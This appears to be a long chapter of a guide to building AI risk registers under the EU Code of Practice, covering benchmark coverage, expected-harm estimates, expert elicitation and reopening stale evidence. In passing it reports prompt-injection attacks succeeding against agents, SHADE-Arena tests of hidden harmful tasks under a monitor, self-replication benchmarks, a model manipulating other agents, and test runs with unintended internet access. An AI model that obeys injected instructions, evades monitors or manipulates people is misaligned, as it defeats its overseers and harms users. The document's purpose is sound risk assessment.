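The obvious way to compare their maps is to count how often they agree, but this is misleading when most cells are empty. Suppose the developer has ten tests and the 11 steps above, which makes 110 pairs. Each person marks ten pairs as filled, but they choose the same pair only five times. They agree on those five and on 95 empty pairs, which is 100 of 110, or 91%. Kappa, which also measured agreement between the BenchRisk raters, corrects for this:

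$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, 0.91, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance, 0.83. Kappa is about 0.45, which better reflects that the two people agreed on only half of the filled cells.

The same caution applies to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), which maps 40 benchmarks and five related resources against ten risks. The first author filled in the 450 cells, and three language models then looked for mistakes. In 99.1% of the cells, none of them suggested a change. Li and colleagues say this isn't an independent check and probably overstates the map's reliability, because the models started from the existing answers.

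A good second rater didn't build the tests and has no reason to want the cells filled. The developer should record disagreements between raters, since a cell that two people read differently probably needs a better test.

### Public benchmarks and the Code's four risks

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how well public benchmarks cover the Code. They read the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these companies used, and chose five that might bear on safety. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

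The Code lists model capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, and propensities, which are tendencies such as making things up. Prandi and colleagues used 13 capabilities and nine propensities. Human experts labelled each of 597 sampled questions with the capabilities and propensities it tested. Three language models labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts, then labelled all the questions. Its agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

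Finally, the team decided which capabilities and propensities belonged to each of the four risks:

| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Largest component | Questions on the most relevant capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88% | 104,640 on making things up | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 1,857 on a tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 17 |
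| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 1,353 on lawlessness | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 813 on misalignment | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

Coverage in the last column is much worse than the shares suggest. Only 17 of the nearly 195,000 questions test knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment come from philosophy exams and test whether a model knows ethical theories, which is weak evidence of whether it would follow its developer's instructions. The shares are also sums of labels, and a question can have several labels, so some questions are probably counted more than once.

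The 88% figure for entry C is the most misleading. A developer that relied on it would conclude that manipulation was its best-tested risk. Most of the questions counted in that figure are ordinary exam questions. The team included them because it treated a wrong answer as a kind of making things up, and making things up as part of manipulation. A model could answer all of them correctly and still be very good at manipulating people.

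The kappa figures measure agreement about the labels on individual questions, so they don't settle this. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities make up each risk, so Prandi and colleagues had to decide, and they acknowledge that their mapping is an interpretation. Other experts might have decided differently.

### What the zeros mean

The zeros apply only to six benchmarks. Other benchmarks cover some of these abilities, including two that Li and colleagues describe. RepliBench has 86 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself to other computers, and SHADE-Arena tests whether an agent can carry out a hidden harmful task while a monitor watches. Prandi and colleagues also left out SecureBio's tests, although their survey showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. Including them would presumably have raised the count for biology.

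Developers and governments also run tests that they don't publish. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, but the report was its first public analysis of the trends it had seen. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations, but argue that evidence outside the public record can't serve public accountability. That is a good point about what outsiders can check, but a developer mapping its own register should still count its private tests.

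Developers also differ in what they disclose about their own testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies using evidence collected up to June 2026. It credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of autonomous research and criticises xAI for having no data on it. None of the 194,955 questions tested this ability. The same cell can therefore contain evidence for one company and be empty for another.

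By September 2026, Emmerson and colleagues could find public benchmarks for all four risks, although they say coverage is still uneven. The gap that Prandi and colleagues measured in 2025 has probably narrowed, but the two studies chose their benchmarks differently, so nobody can calculate by how much.

### Full cells that leave gaps

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how much their makers already knew about the risk:

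| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Known risks, with tests fixed in advance | 170 (81%) |
| New examples of risks that people anticipate but don't fully understand | 33 |
| Problems that other researchers have documented but safety tests rarely include | 5 |
| Behaviour that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

Most entries in a register need tests for known risks, but a developer that uses only the 170 benchmarks of this kind can fill every cell and still learn nothing about risks missing from its list. Yu and colleagues also found that only 72 of all the benchmarks they reviewed (34%) list the risks they leave out. For the rest, the person doing the mapping has to identify what is missing.

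The counts by Li and colleagues have a similar weakness, because a high count can hide gaps in what the benchmarks test. Nine of their 40 core benchmarks mainly test risks from several agents working together, but all nine run in sandboxes and give the agents only a limited set of tools. Seven mainly test an agent's memory, but none of these tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises a long conversation to save space, which has already happened in real use. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, such as behaving consistently when someone rewords a request, but none has it as its main subject.

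Two tests in the same cell can also give opposite results. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. When Li and colleagues tested 12 models, the attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time in AgentDojo and never in 50 attempts in InjecAgent. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same results. A developer that had run only one of these tests would have filled the cell without knowing that the other would give the opposite result. A filled cell therefore shows that someone has run a test, but the developer still has to grade each test.

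### What to write in entry C

Entry C is currently marked "No test", which a hurried reader could take to mean that nobody found a problem. When a model fails a test, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability, but a test that nobody ran is no evidence either way. The exception is when the developer skipped the test because it expected a bad result, which is a small reason for concern.

The entry should explain why each step is empty, because the reason affects what to do next. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from AI developers for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* and found at least two reasons. Sometimes nobody has a reliable method, as with the working conditions of data labelers, which only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned. In other cases, developers know how to do the work but have stopped. They used to report environmental costs fairly often,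 but reporting has fallen sharply since 2023. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 3, how much detail the reports gave on seven social impacts. The 186 reports that developers published with their models averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap arises because the team found the outside evaluations by searching for work on these impacts, but included developers' reports even if those didn't mention the impacts. Still, a developer with no evaluation for a risk entry may find that someone outside the company has already done one.

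The developer also has to state the gap in plain words. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard of test results. Twenty said they understood what a score meant, but only ten said they understood what it didn't represent. This was a small convenience sample, and people were rating their own understanding. A good entry for C might read:

"Nobody has tested any of the four steps on this model. On 15 September 2026 we searched for public benchmarks and found some relevant to step 1. Testing step 4 would require a study with people, which we have not started. We have not tested whether refusal training or account monitoring works against this risk. The likelihood is unknown, and this entry does not mean the risk is low."

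How to turn "unknown" into a rating is a separate decision, but the developer can act before it has one.

### Four ways to respond

The most direct response is to commission a test. For step 1, the developer could run existing benchmarks of requests for manipulative material, which would take days. The results might be worrying, since seven of the nine companies in an overview by Emmerson and colleagues scored lowest for safety on manipulation. Anthropic's models scored about 60 there and 86 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, where higher is safer. These scores mostly reflect whether a model goes along with a harmful request, so they don't show whether its messages would persuade anyone. Manipulation was also the hardest risk to test in new wording. When the team reworded benchmark items or put them in a new setting, a human checker thought only 16 of 24 manipulation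 items still tested the same harm, compared with 23 of 24 for loss of control.

Testing step 4 requires human participants. The developer could show one group messages that the model has tailored to each reader, show another group a standard message, and compare how many in each group agree with a harmless claim some weeks later. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would require about 1,600 people in each group. An effect of that size would matter, because a campaign that reached a million people would change 50,000 minds. The trial would be much larger than the laboratory study of biology novices, but each person would spend minutes on it instead of weeks. The harmless claim would be a proxy, so entry C would have the same weakness as entry B.

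If an outside evaluator runs the test, the two sides should agree on the arrangements first. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists seven matters to settle: what the evaluators may examine, how they gather information, how long they have, when they start, the terms of the work, how they disclose findings, and what happens if they find something serious. The last matters most when a risk entry has no evaluation yet, because neither side knows what the test will show.

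The developer can also look for evidence beyond its own model, such as incident records and studies of other models. For example, in Li and colleagues' MAGPIE benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed manipulative behaviour in 38% of cases while working with other AI agents. This would be weak evidence for entry C, because it concerns another company's model and the manipulation wasn't aimed at the public. But it gives the developer a reason not to assume that its own model would never manipulate anyone.

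Adding safeguards can help before anyone knows how persuasive the model is. Step 3 is a good place to start because a campaign has to produce many messages. The developer could cap how many personalised messages one account can generate and have staff review accounts that reach the cap. Someone could get around this by opening many accounts, so the developer would have to test the cap before relying much on it.

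Finally, the developer can restrict the release by withholding the model or offering bulk use only to customers it has vetted. The Future of Life Institute describes models that companies judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. One of the leading examples was Anthropic's Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Those restrictions followed alarming results, but for entry C the developer would be imposing them because it had no results. That is harder to defend inside a company, and it would inconvenience charities and shops that write to their supporters and customers for ordinary reasons.

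### Choosing between them

The choice depends mainly on whether the harm could be undone and whether a useful test could finish before the model's release date. If entry B had no evidence, the developer should hold back the model or keep its help with biology switched off, because releasing a dangerous biological agent even once could be irreversible. A manipulation campaign can also do lasting damage, but it needs time and volume, so the developer has some chance of noticing it and closing the accounts.

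For entry C, a reasonable plan would be to run the step 1 benchmarks and test account monitoring before release, since both are quick. The developer would then release the model with a cap on personalised messages and start the trial with people. The developer could raise the cap if the trial found little effect, or keep it while building a stronger safeguard if the effect was large. The entry should give the trial's due date and name the person responsible, because a temporary measure with no date tends to become permanent.

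Anyone can invent a frightening scenario, so a developer that restricted its model for every risk entry without an evaluation might never release anything. This is a good reason to require a scenario with plausible steps before listing a risk, and to save the most demanding responses for severe harms. Many entries without an evaluation need only a simple test or a note about what outsiders have found.

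Empty cells also give developers a reason to map their tests less finely. A developer that maps tests to individual steps will find more gaps than one that maps them to whole entries, so its register will look worse. The invented developer found one gap when it looked at entries and five when it looked at steps, for the same model. Anyone comparing two registers should therefore check how each developer searched for gaps before comparing the number of empty cells.

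## Turning linked evidence into a risk rating

Entry A now has a test of what the model can do and a test of its safeguards, and the developer knows the main weaknesses of both tests. The developer still has to decide how large the risk is and whether to accept it. Both decisions also depend on things no test measures, such as how many people will try to misuse the model.

For misuse risks, the usual calculation multiplies three numbers. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write it as

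$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from each success. They do this for each type of attack, subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and add up the results.

In a register, it helps to split *P* into the chance of getting past the safeguards and the chance of then succeeding with the model's help. Entry A therefore needs assumptions about attempts, safeguards, capability and harm. Because these values are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any one makes the result wrong by a factor of ten.

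### What the Code requires

Under Measure 3.4 of the Code of Practice, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They can express the estimate as a single word such as "moderate", a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", a pair of numerical ranges, or a probability distribution. The methods have to be state of the art, but the Code doesn't specify which methods qualify.

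Under Measure 4.1, the developer decides how it will judge whether the risk is acceptable. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers in advance, based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and then applies them with a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

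The developer has to take its Measure 3.4 risk estimate into account, but the tiers need only refer to capabilities. The developer could therefore estimate a risk carefully and still base its decision mostly on a test score.

Developers may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four risks that the Code names. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, so the invented developer needs a measurable capability tier for entry C, but it has no test for that entry.

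### Entry A with ranges

Suppose the developer has now checked how much its safeguards overlap and found that the classifier missed 10 of the 20 requests that the model answered. This means 1 request in 20 gets past both refusal training and the classifier. Staff have also started to review some accounts that the classifier didn't flag. The share of requests that gets through falls to 1 in 100 if these reviews stop 80% of the remaining requests, as monitoring did in its own test, but stays at 1 in 20 if they stop none.

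| Assumption | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,000 | A guess |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 200 test requests |
| Share of those that get into a network | 30% | 60% | 12 of 40 tasks, and double that score |
| Share of those that go on to steal or lock data | 100% | 100% | No evidence, so the highest possible value |
| **Successful attacks per year** | **3** | **30** | |

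If the developer had assumed that its safeguards fail independently, only 1 request in 1,000 would have got through, and the estimate would have been 0.3 successes a year, or 0.6 with the higher success rate. The chance of at least one successful attack in a given year is about 25% at 0.3 successes a year and about 95% at 3 a year.

Suppose the developer had also decided in advance to accept at most ten successful attacks a year. The estimate that assumed independence would have been well below that limit. The range of 3 to 30 extends above it, so the developer can't yet call the risk acceptable. The next step is to check whether the account reviews work, because confirming that they do would narrow the range to between 3 and 6. Confirming instead that the model's success rate is 30% would still leave the top of the range at 15.

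Multiplying the lowest values together and the highest values together gives the widest possible range. Many analysts instead use a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random combinations. If each input were spread evenly across its range on a logarithmic scale, nine in ten combinations would give between about 4 and 21 successes. This assumes that the inputs are unrelated, but a skilled attacker is probably better both at getting past the safeguards and at using the model's answers.

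In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts and find that most current risk models assume without good reason that their inputs are independent. Checking this takes a lot of work, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45. They think this is a good argument for using few inputs.

The estimate also depends on whether an "attempt" is a request or a person, because the safeguard figures are for single requests. If the 1,000 attempts are people who each send 20 requests, and each request has the same independent chance of getting through, between 18% and 64% of these people would get an answer, and the estimate would be about 55 to 385 successes a year. The developer has to count requests or people consistently. If it counts people, it also needs evidence about how soon monitoring closes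 their accounts.

The harm from each success is also uncertain. If a break-in costs a small company between €50,000 and €500,000, then 3 to 30 break-ins cost between €150,000 and €15 million. Real damage figures can differ by at least as much. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The two figures measure different things, but a developer that used only reported losses would greatly underestimate the harm.

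### The weakest step

The weakest step in entry A's calculation is treating a test score as a real-world success rate. The model solved 12 of 40 practice tasks, and the table lists this as a 30% chance of breaking into a company. Nobody has shown that the two rates are equal. Defenders on real networks would lower the rate, while attackers' ability to try again or choose an easier target would raise it. Doubling the score allows for better elicitation, but not for the difference between a practice computer and a company.

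The number of attempts and the 30% are both guesses, but readers are less likely to question the 30% because it looks like a measurement.

### Asking experts to translate the scores

Since 2025, researchers have tried to fill this gap by showing experts a benchmark result and asking what it would mean for a real attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot on one step of one scenario, in which a criminal group tries to create and use malware against a large company. Forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI. The experts then saw five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty from a benchmark called Cybench. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve.

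They put the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Leading models have improved a lot since then, so the second range is probably closer today.

The experts, who worked in two groups, disagreed about what the puzzles show. On a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, one group's final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both of the other group's were 33%. The first group thought that a model that could solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals, many of whom have limited skills. The second thought that solving isolated puzzles would add little, because real malware development involves many connected problems. Averaging the two groups' estimates would give a number that none of the experts chose.

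Seven experts answered every question in the pilot. Murray and colleagues removed two who had misunderstood what was asked, and the others had only 15 minutes per puzzle. Some said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty encouraged them to raise their estimate each time.

In December, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) published a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, with nine models of different cyberattacks. Each model estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do, with and without AI. The researchers assumed that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities, so a developer using this method would still have to account for its own safeguards.

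Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached estimated the inputs for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company. Even this required about 50 estimates from each expert. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Each simulation draw took all its inputs from one expert, so that a pessimist's attack numbers were combined with the same pessimist's success rates.

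The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked it.

For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to act as five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, where people had also made estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the model's. The model's estimates for the other scenarios may therefore be too low. They implied that AI reduced the risk in two scenarios, partly because the model gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Jackson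 and colleagues also point out that asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is circular.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their results may still be useful for comparisons, since two risk models can give different estimates of total damage but rank the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most.

For entry A, the developer could ask a panel how often a low-skilled attacker would get into a small company with full help from a model that solves 12 of the 40 tasks. If the panel said 5% to 60%, the estimate would be 0.5 to 30 successes a year. The top of the range would be the same as before, so the developer still couldn't accept the risk, but the developer would no longer be treating the model's score as a success rate.

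### Words or numbers

Anthropic rates the catastrophic risks of its models in words. In 2025, for example, Bowman and colleagues described the risk of harmful autonomous action as "very low, but not fully negligible". One reader could take this to mean a chance of one in a thousand and another one in a million, and the wording is consistent with both.

Numerical estimates make disagreements like this visible. They also let a developer add up its risks, which it can't do with labels such as "low" and "moderate". The developer needs to add them up because Measure 4.1 also covers overall risk.

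But some risks have no sensible numbers yet. Anterola and colleagues worked out an illustrative threshold for cyber risk, largely from their own assumptions, but found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support any number. Nobody can count attempts by misaligned models either. A developer that had to give a figure would probably make one up, and people would trust it more than they should. Jackson and colleagues warn that adding detail to a risk model can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. They also point out that nobody can check a model of catastrophes against outcomes, because the catastrophes haven't happened.

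Verbal ratings can still be scrutinized. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR could challenge a rating of "very low" because Anthropic had written out its argument, which gave METR more to examine than a number alone would have.

A good compromise is to define the words in advance. The invented developer could rate an entry Low if it expects fewer than one successful attack a year, Moderate if it expects one to ten, and High if it expects more than ten. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving a range, such as 25% to 50% instead of 40%, and describing how strong the knowledge behind it is. The grades on the links already show how strong that knowledge is.

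### Rules for thin evidence

A developer needs rules for gaps before it starts rating:

- Keep every step in the calculation. A step with no evidence gets the highest value that the developer can't rule out, which is often 100%.
- Give no credit to a safeguard that nobody has tested against this risk.
- If a link is Weak, widen the range to cover what would happen if its main weakness turned out to matter.
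- If nobody has graded a link, treat it as if it were empty.
- Compare the top of the range with the limit. If there is no range, raise the verbal rating by at least one level.

To check a risk rating, the developer can delete a piece of evidence and rate the entry again. If the risk rating falls, the rating method is flawed, because the developer could make a model look safer by cancelling a test.

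The rules are deliberately cautious. Jackson and colleagues suggest that deciding whether a risk is below a threshold may need conservative assumptions and upper limits, while rougher estimates may be enough for choosing which safeguard to improve. The Code's introduction also refers to the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that can't yet be fully assessed from scientific data.

Under these rules, entry A is High, because the top of its range is above ten:

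"We provisionally rate this risk as high. We expect 3 to 30 successful attacks a year, counting each of 1,000 requests once, and our limit is ten. The number of requests is a guess, our success rate comes from practice tasks, and we have not tested what happens after a break-in."

Entry C has no test for any step and no tested safeguards, so the developer has to assume that the model can manipulate people and that nothing would stop it. For Measure 4.1, the developer could define the tier as reached when the model's messages raise agreement with a claim by five percentage points in the planned trial. Until the trial finishes, it should treat the model as having reached that tier and rely on the cap on personalised messages. If it can't test the cap before release, it should switch off bulk use or delay the release.

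In a new register, most entries could easily end up High, leaving the developer unable to tell which matter most. The developer can reduce this problem by recording how much of each rating comes from missing evidence, as in "Moderate on the evidence, High because nobody has tested step 4". That entry needs a test, while one rated High on good evidence needs a safeguard. The highest value that the developer can't rule out should also be realistic. For example, if only 5,000 people use the model, there can't be a million attackers.

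### Anthropic's August 2026 rating

Anthropic faced this kind of choice in August 2026, when it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would likely still support "very low" but chose the more cautious rating because it was less certain.

The risk report uses much the same calculation as entry A, with words instead of numbers. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic breaks the risk into the chance that a kind of misalignment exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. thezvi accepts this as a definition but doubts that anyone can measure the parts. Two of the parts also overlap. Anthropic says that harm from unknown misalignment across many situations is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". thezvi disagrees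 because, if such misalignment existed, the company's checks would already have missed it.

A rating should allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong, which is the best reason for raising this one. Suppose an argument implies a risk of 1 in 10,000, but the risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. If there is a 5% chance that it is wrong, the overall risk is about 6 in 10,000. If new incidents raise that chance to 10%, the overall risk rises to about 11 in 10,000, although the argument itself hasn't changed. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic gave none.)

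The incidents affected the argument, because several of Anthropic's claims depend on the company noticing bad behaviour. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. thezvi agrees with the higher rating and would have chosen it even if all of Anthropic's main claims had seemed convincing.

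However, raising a rating because of uncertainty makes it harder to interpret. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether Anthropic found more danger or became less sure of its reasoning. The Axios headline *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) is only partly right. If admitting uncertainty leads to headlines like that, other companies may prefer to leave their ratings unchanged and say less about their doubts.

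It is also hard to tell how consistently Anthropic applies the principle. Its rating for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons stayed at "low" even though rud.is (2026) reports substantial uncertainty. Anthropic may already have allowed for that uncertainty, but the rating alone doesn't show whether it did.

The higher rating may not reflect caution. thezvi points out that Anthropic rates one part of the misalignment risk, from people who deliberately make a model misaligned, as "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so on that reading "low" was the lowest overall rating consistent with Anthropic's own claims.

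Anthropic was probably right to raise the rating. The incidents had weakened an assumption that much of its case relied on, and keeping the rating at "very low" would have meant ignoring this because nobody had yet rewritten the argument. Anthropic also helpfully disclosed which rating it thought its arguments supported. A register can do the same by recording both ratings, the reason for the difference, and what evidence would justify lowering the higher one.

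## Reopening entries when evidence goes out of date

Entry A's rating depends on a test that the developer ran on 1 September 2026, with one attempt per task and standard tools. By December, attackers may have better tools, or the developer may have trained the model further. The score will still be accurate for the September test, but it may no longer reflect what the model in use can do.

A developer can plan for evidence going out of date by writing down reopening conditions in advance. These are events that make an entry's evidence invalid until someone reviews it.

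### How a link goes out of date

Better tools can overturn a result even if the model hasn't changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same set of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. The second run also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000, so an attacker would have no reason to prefer the worse method.

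More computing time has a similar effect because it allows more attempts. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the benchmark's research-level mathematics problems (13%) in each of two runs, and eight different problems (17%) across both. If computing gets cheaper, an attacker with a fixed budget can afford more attempts, and a result based on one attempt becomes less relevant.

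Anthropic treats almost every newly fine-tuned model as needing fresh alignment evidence, because even a little fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. The company exempts only patches that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute, and only if it has good reason to think they won't affect the behaviour in question.

A new access route can let people reach the model without the safeguards that an entry relies on, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

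Test questions can also leak into training data. *Frontier Lag* cites an earlier study that found researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to ChatGPT's models in roughly a year. A leak makes a model look more capable than it is. That would make the developer too cautious about entry A, but a leaked safeguard test would make the developer too confident in the safeguard. If the 200 biology requests got into the classifier's training data, it could learn to block those 200 and still miss new ones.

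Testers can look for leaks by keeping some questions secret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 secret. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the secret ones. A leak would tend to produce the opposite pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant, so this is only mild reassurance.

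Finally, the test itself may be faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a new version of FrontierMath, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier correction to past results, made in January after Epoch AI found two faulty Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI regraded the answers it had on file for one problem, where the grading was wrong, and reran the other, where the question was wrong, on every model that had scored above 10%. A developer that keeps its models' answers can likewise often correct a link without repeating the whole test.

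### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer measures improvement. Tier 4 went from very hard to saturated in 14 months. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, each drawing on several weeks of research. When Epoch AI launched it on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

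henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, follows the scores upwards. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 reached 90.2%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI, the June update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. These changes are much too small to explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

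A saturated test is still good evidence that a model can do the tasks, but it can no longer show whether the next model is better. A much stronger successor to Astra could gain only about two points on Tier 4. If entry A's 40 tasks became saturated, the developer would know that its model could break into practice computers like these, but it couldn't use the test to tell whether the next model could break into a well-defended company. It would need harder tasks, and should start building them well before the score reaches the top. FrontierMath already has a harder part based on open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and henry reports that Astra solved 2 of the 68.

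### Published research that is already old

Evidence that a developer borrows from academic papers may already be out of date when the papers are published. *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, measured how far out of date such evidence is. The two researchers searched OpenAlex, a public database of academic work, for papers about language models from January 2022 to April 2026. They used an AI model to screen the titles and abstracts of the 112,303 results and kept 18,574 papers that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding.

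The researchers then compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. Among the 12,668 papers they could score, the median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap grew by about four points a year. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Astra at 166. The median gap is about two-thirds of the difference between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Astra, the leading model of September 2026.

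The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the test date. For the rest, the researchers assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

Many papers also left out how the researchers used the model. Of the full texts about models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether that mode was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

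The audit covers academic papers, not developers' own reports, and the researchers didn't rerun any of the tests. Nobody knows how many conclusions would change with a current model. The researchers had predicted that papers with negative conclusions would use models further behind the best available, but they found no clear difference.

For a register, whether a model succeeded or failed matters more than the age of the result alone. If a paper reports that a 2024 model failed at a task, that is weak evidence that a 2026 model would fail too, but if the 2024 model succeeded, the newer one can probably do the task as well. A link to a paper should therefore include the same fields as any other link, and should not repeat a conclusion about "AI" in general.

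### Writing and using the conditions

The developer should write the conditions when it approves the entry, before anyone knows which of them will be inconvenient:

1. Go through each field of the link and ask what change would make it wrong.
2. Turn the answers into conditions that someone else could check, with numbers where possible.
3. Record the date of the test, not the date of the report about it, and set a date for the next review.
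4. Name a person to watch for each kind of event.
5. When something changes, search the register for every link that depends on it, and reopen those links.
6. Until the review is finished, rate the entry as if the reopened evidence were missing.

For the invented register, the conditions might be:

| Link | Reopen if |
|---|---|
| A: 12 of 40 hacking tasks | A new tool or more attempts bring the score to 14 or more, or the developer trains the model further |
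| A: 200 intrusion requests | A safeguard changes, a new route opens, or someone finds a reliable way past the safeguards |
| B: classifier blocked 190 of 200 requests | The same events, or the 200 requests get into training data |
| B: 0 of 60 attempts at the proxy task | The model succeeds once, or the developer trains the model further |
| C: no test | The trial with people finishes or misses its due date |

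The limit of 14 comes from entry A's smaller safety margin, under which 13 tasks was the highest acceptable score.

Step 5 works only if the register records dependencies in both directions, as the table of safeguards already does.

### What the EU's Code requires

The foreseeable conditions that Measure 7.2(2) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires in a Model Report are reopening conditions. Under Measure 7.6, signatories update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risks. The Code gives five examples:

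- one of the listed conditions has occurred;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or tools have changed or will change materially, for example through further training or more computing time;
- people are using the model in materially different ways, or building it into different systems;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
- there is reason to think the assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because evaluation methods have materially improved.

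The last example matters most for lower bounds. A developer that has not changed its model may still have to update its report because someone else has found a much better way to test the model.

The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for an update, without setting a fixed deadline. The rule is stricter when a developer's deliberate change to a model triggers the update. The developer must then finish both the update and the full risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market, but needn't repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

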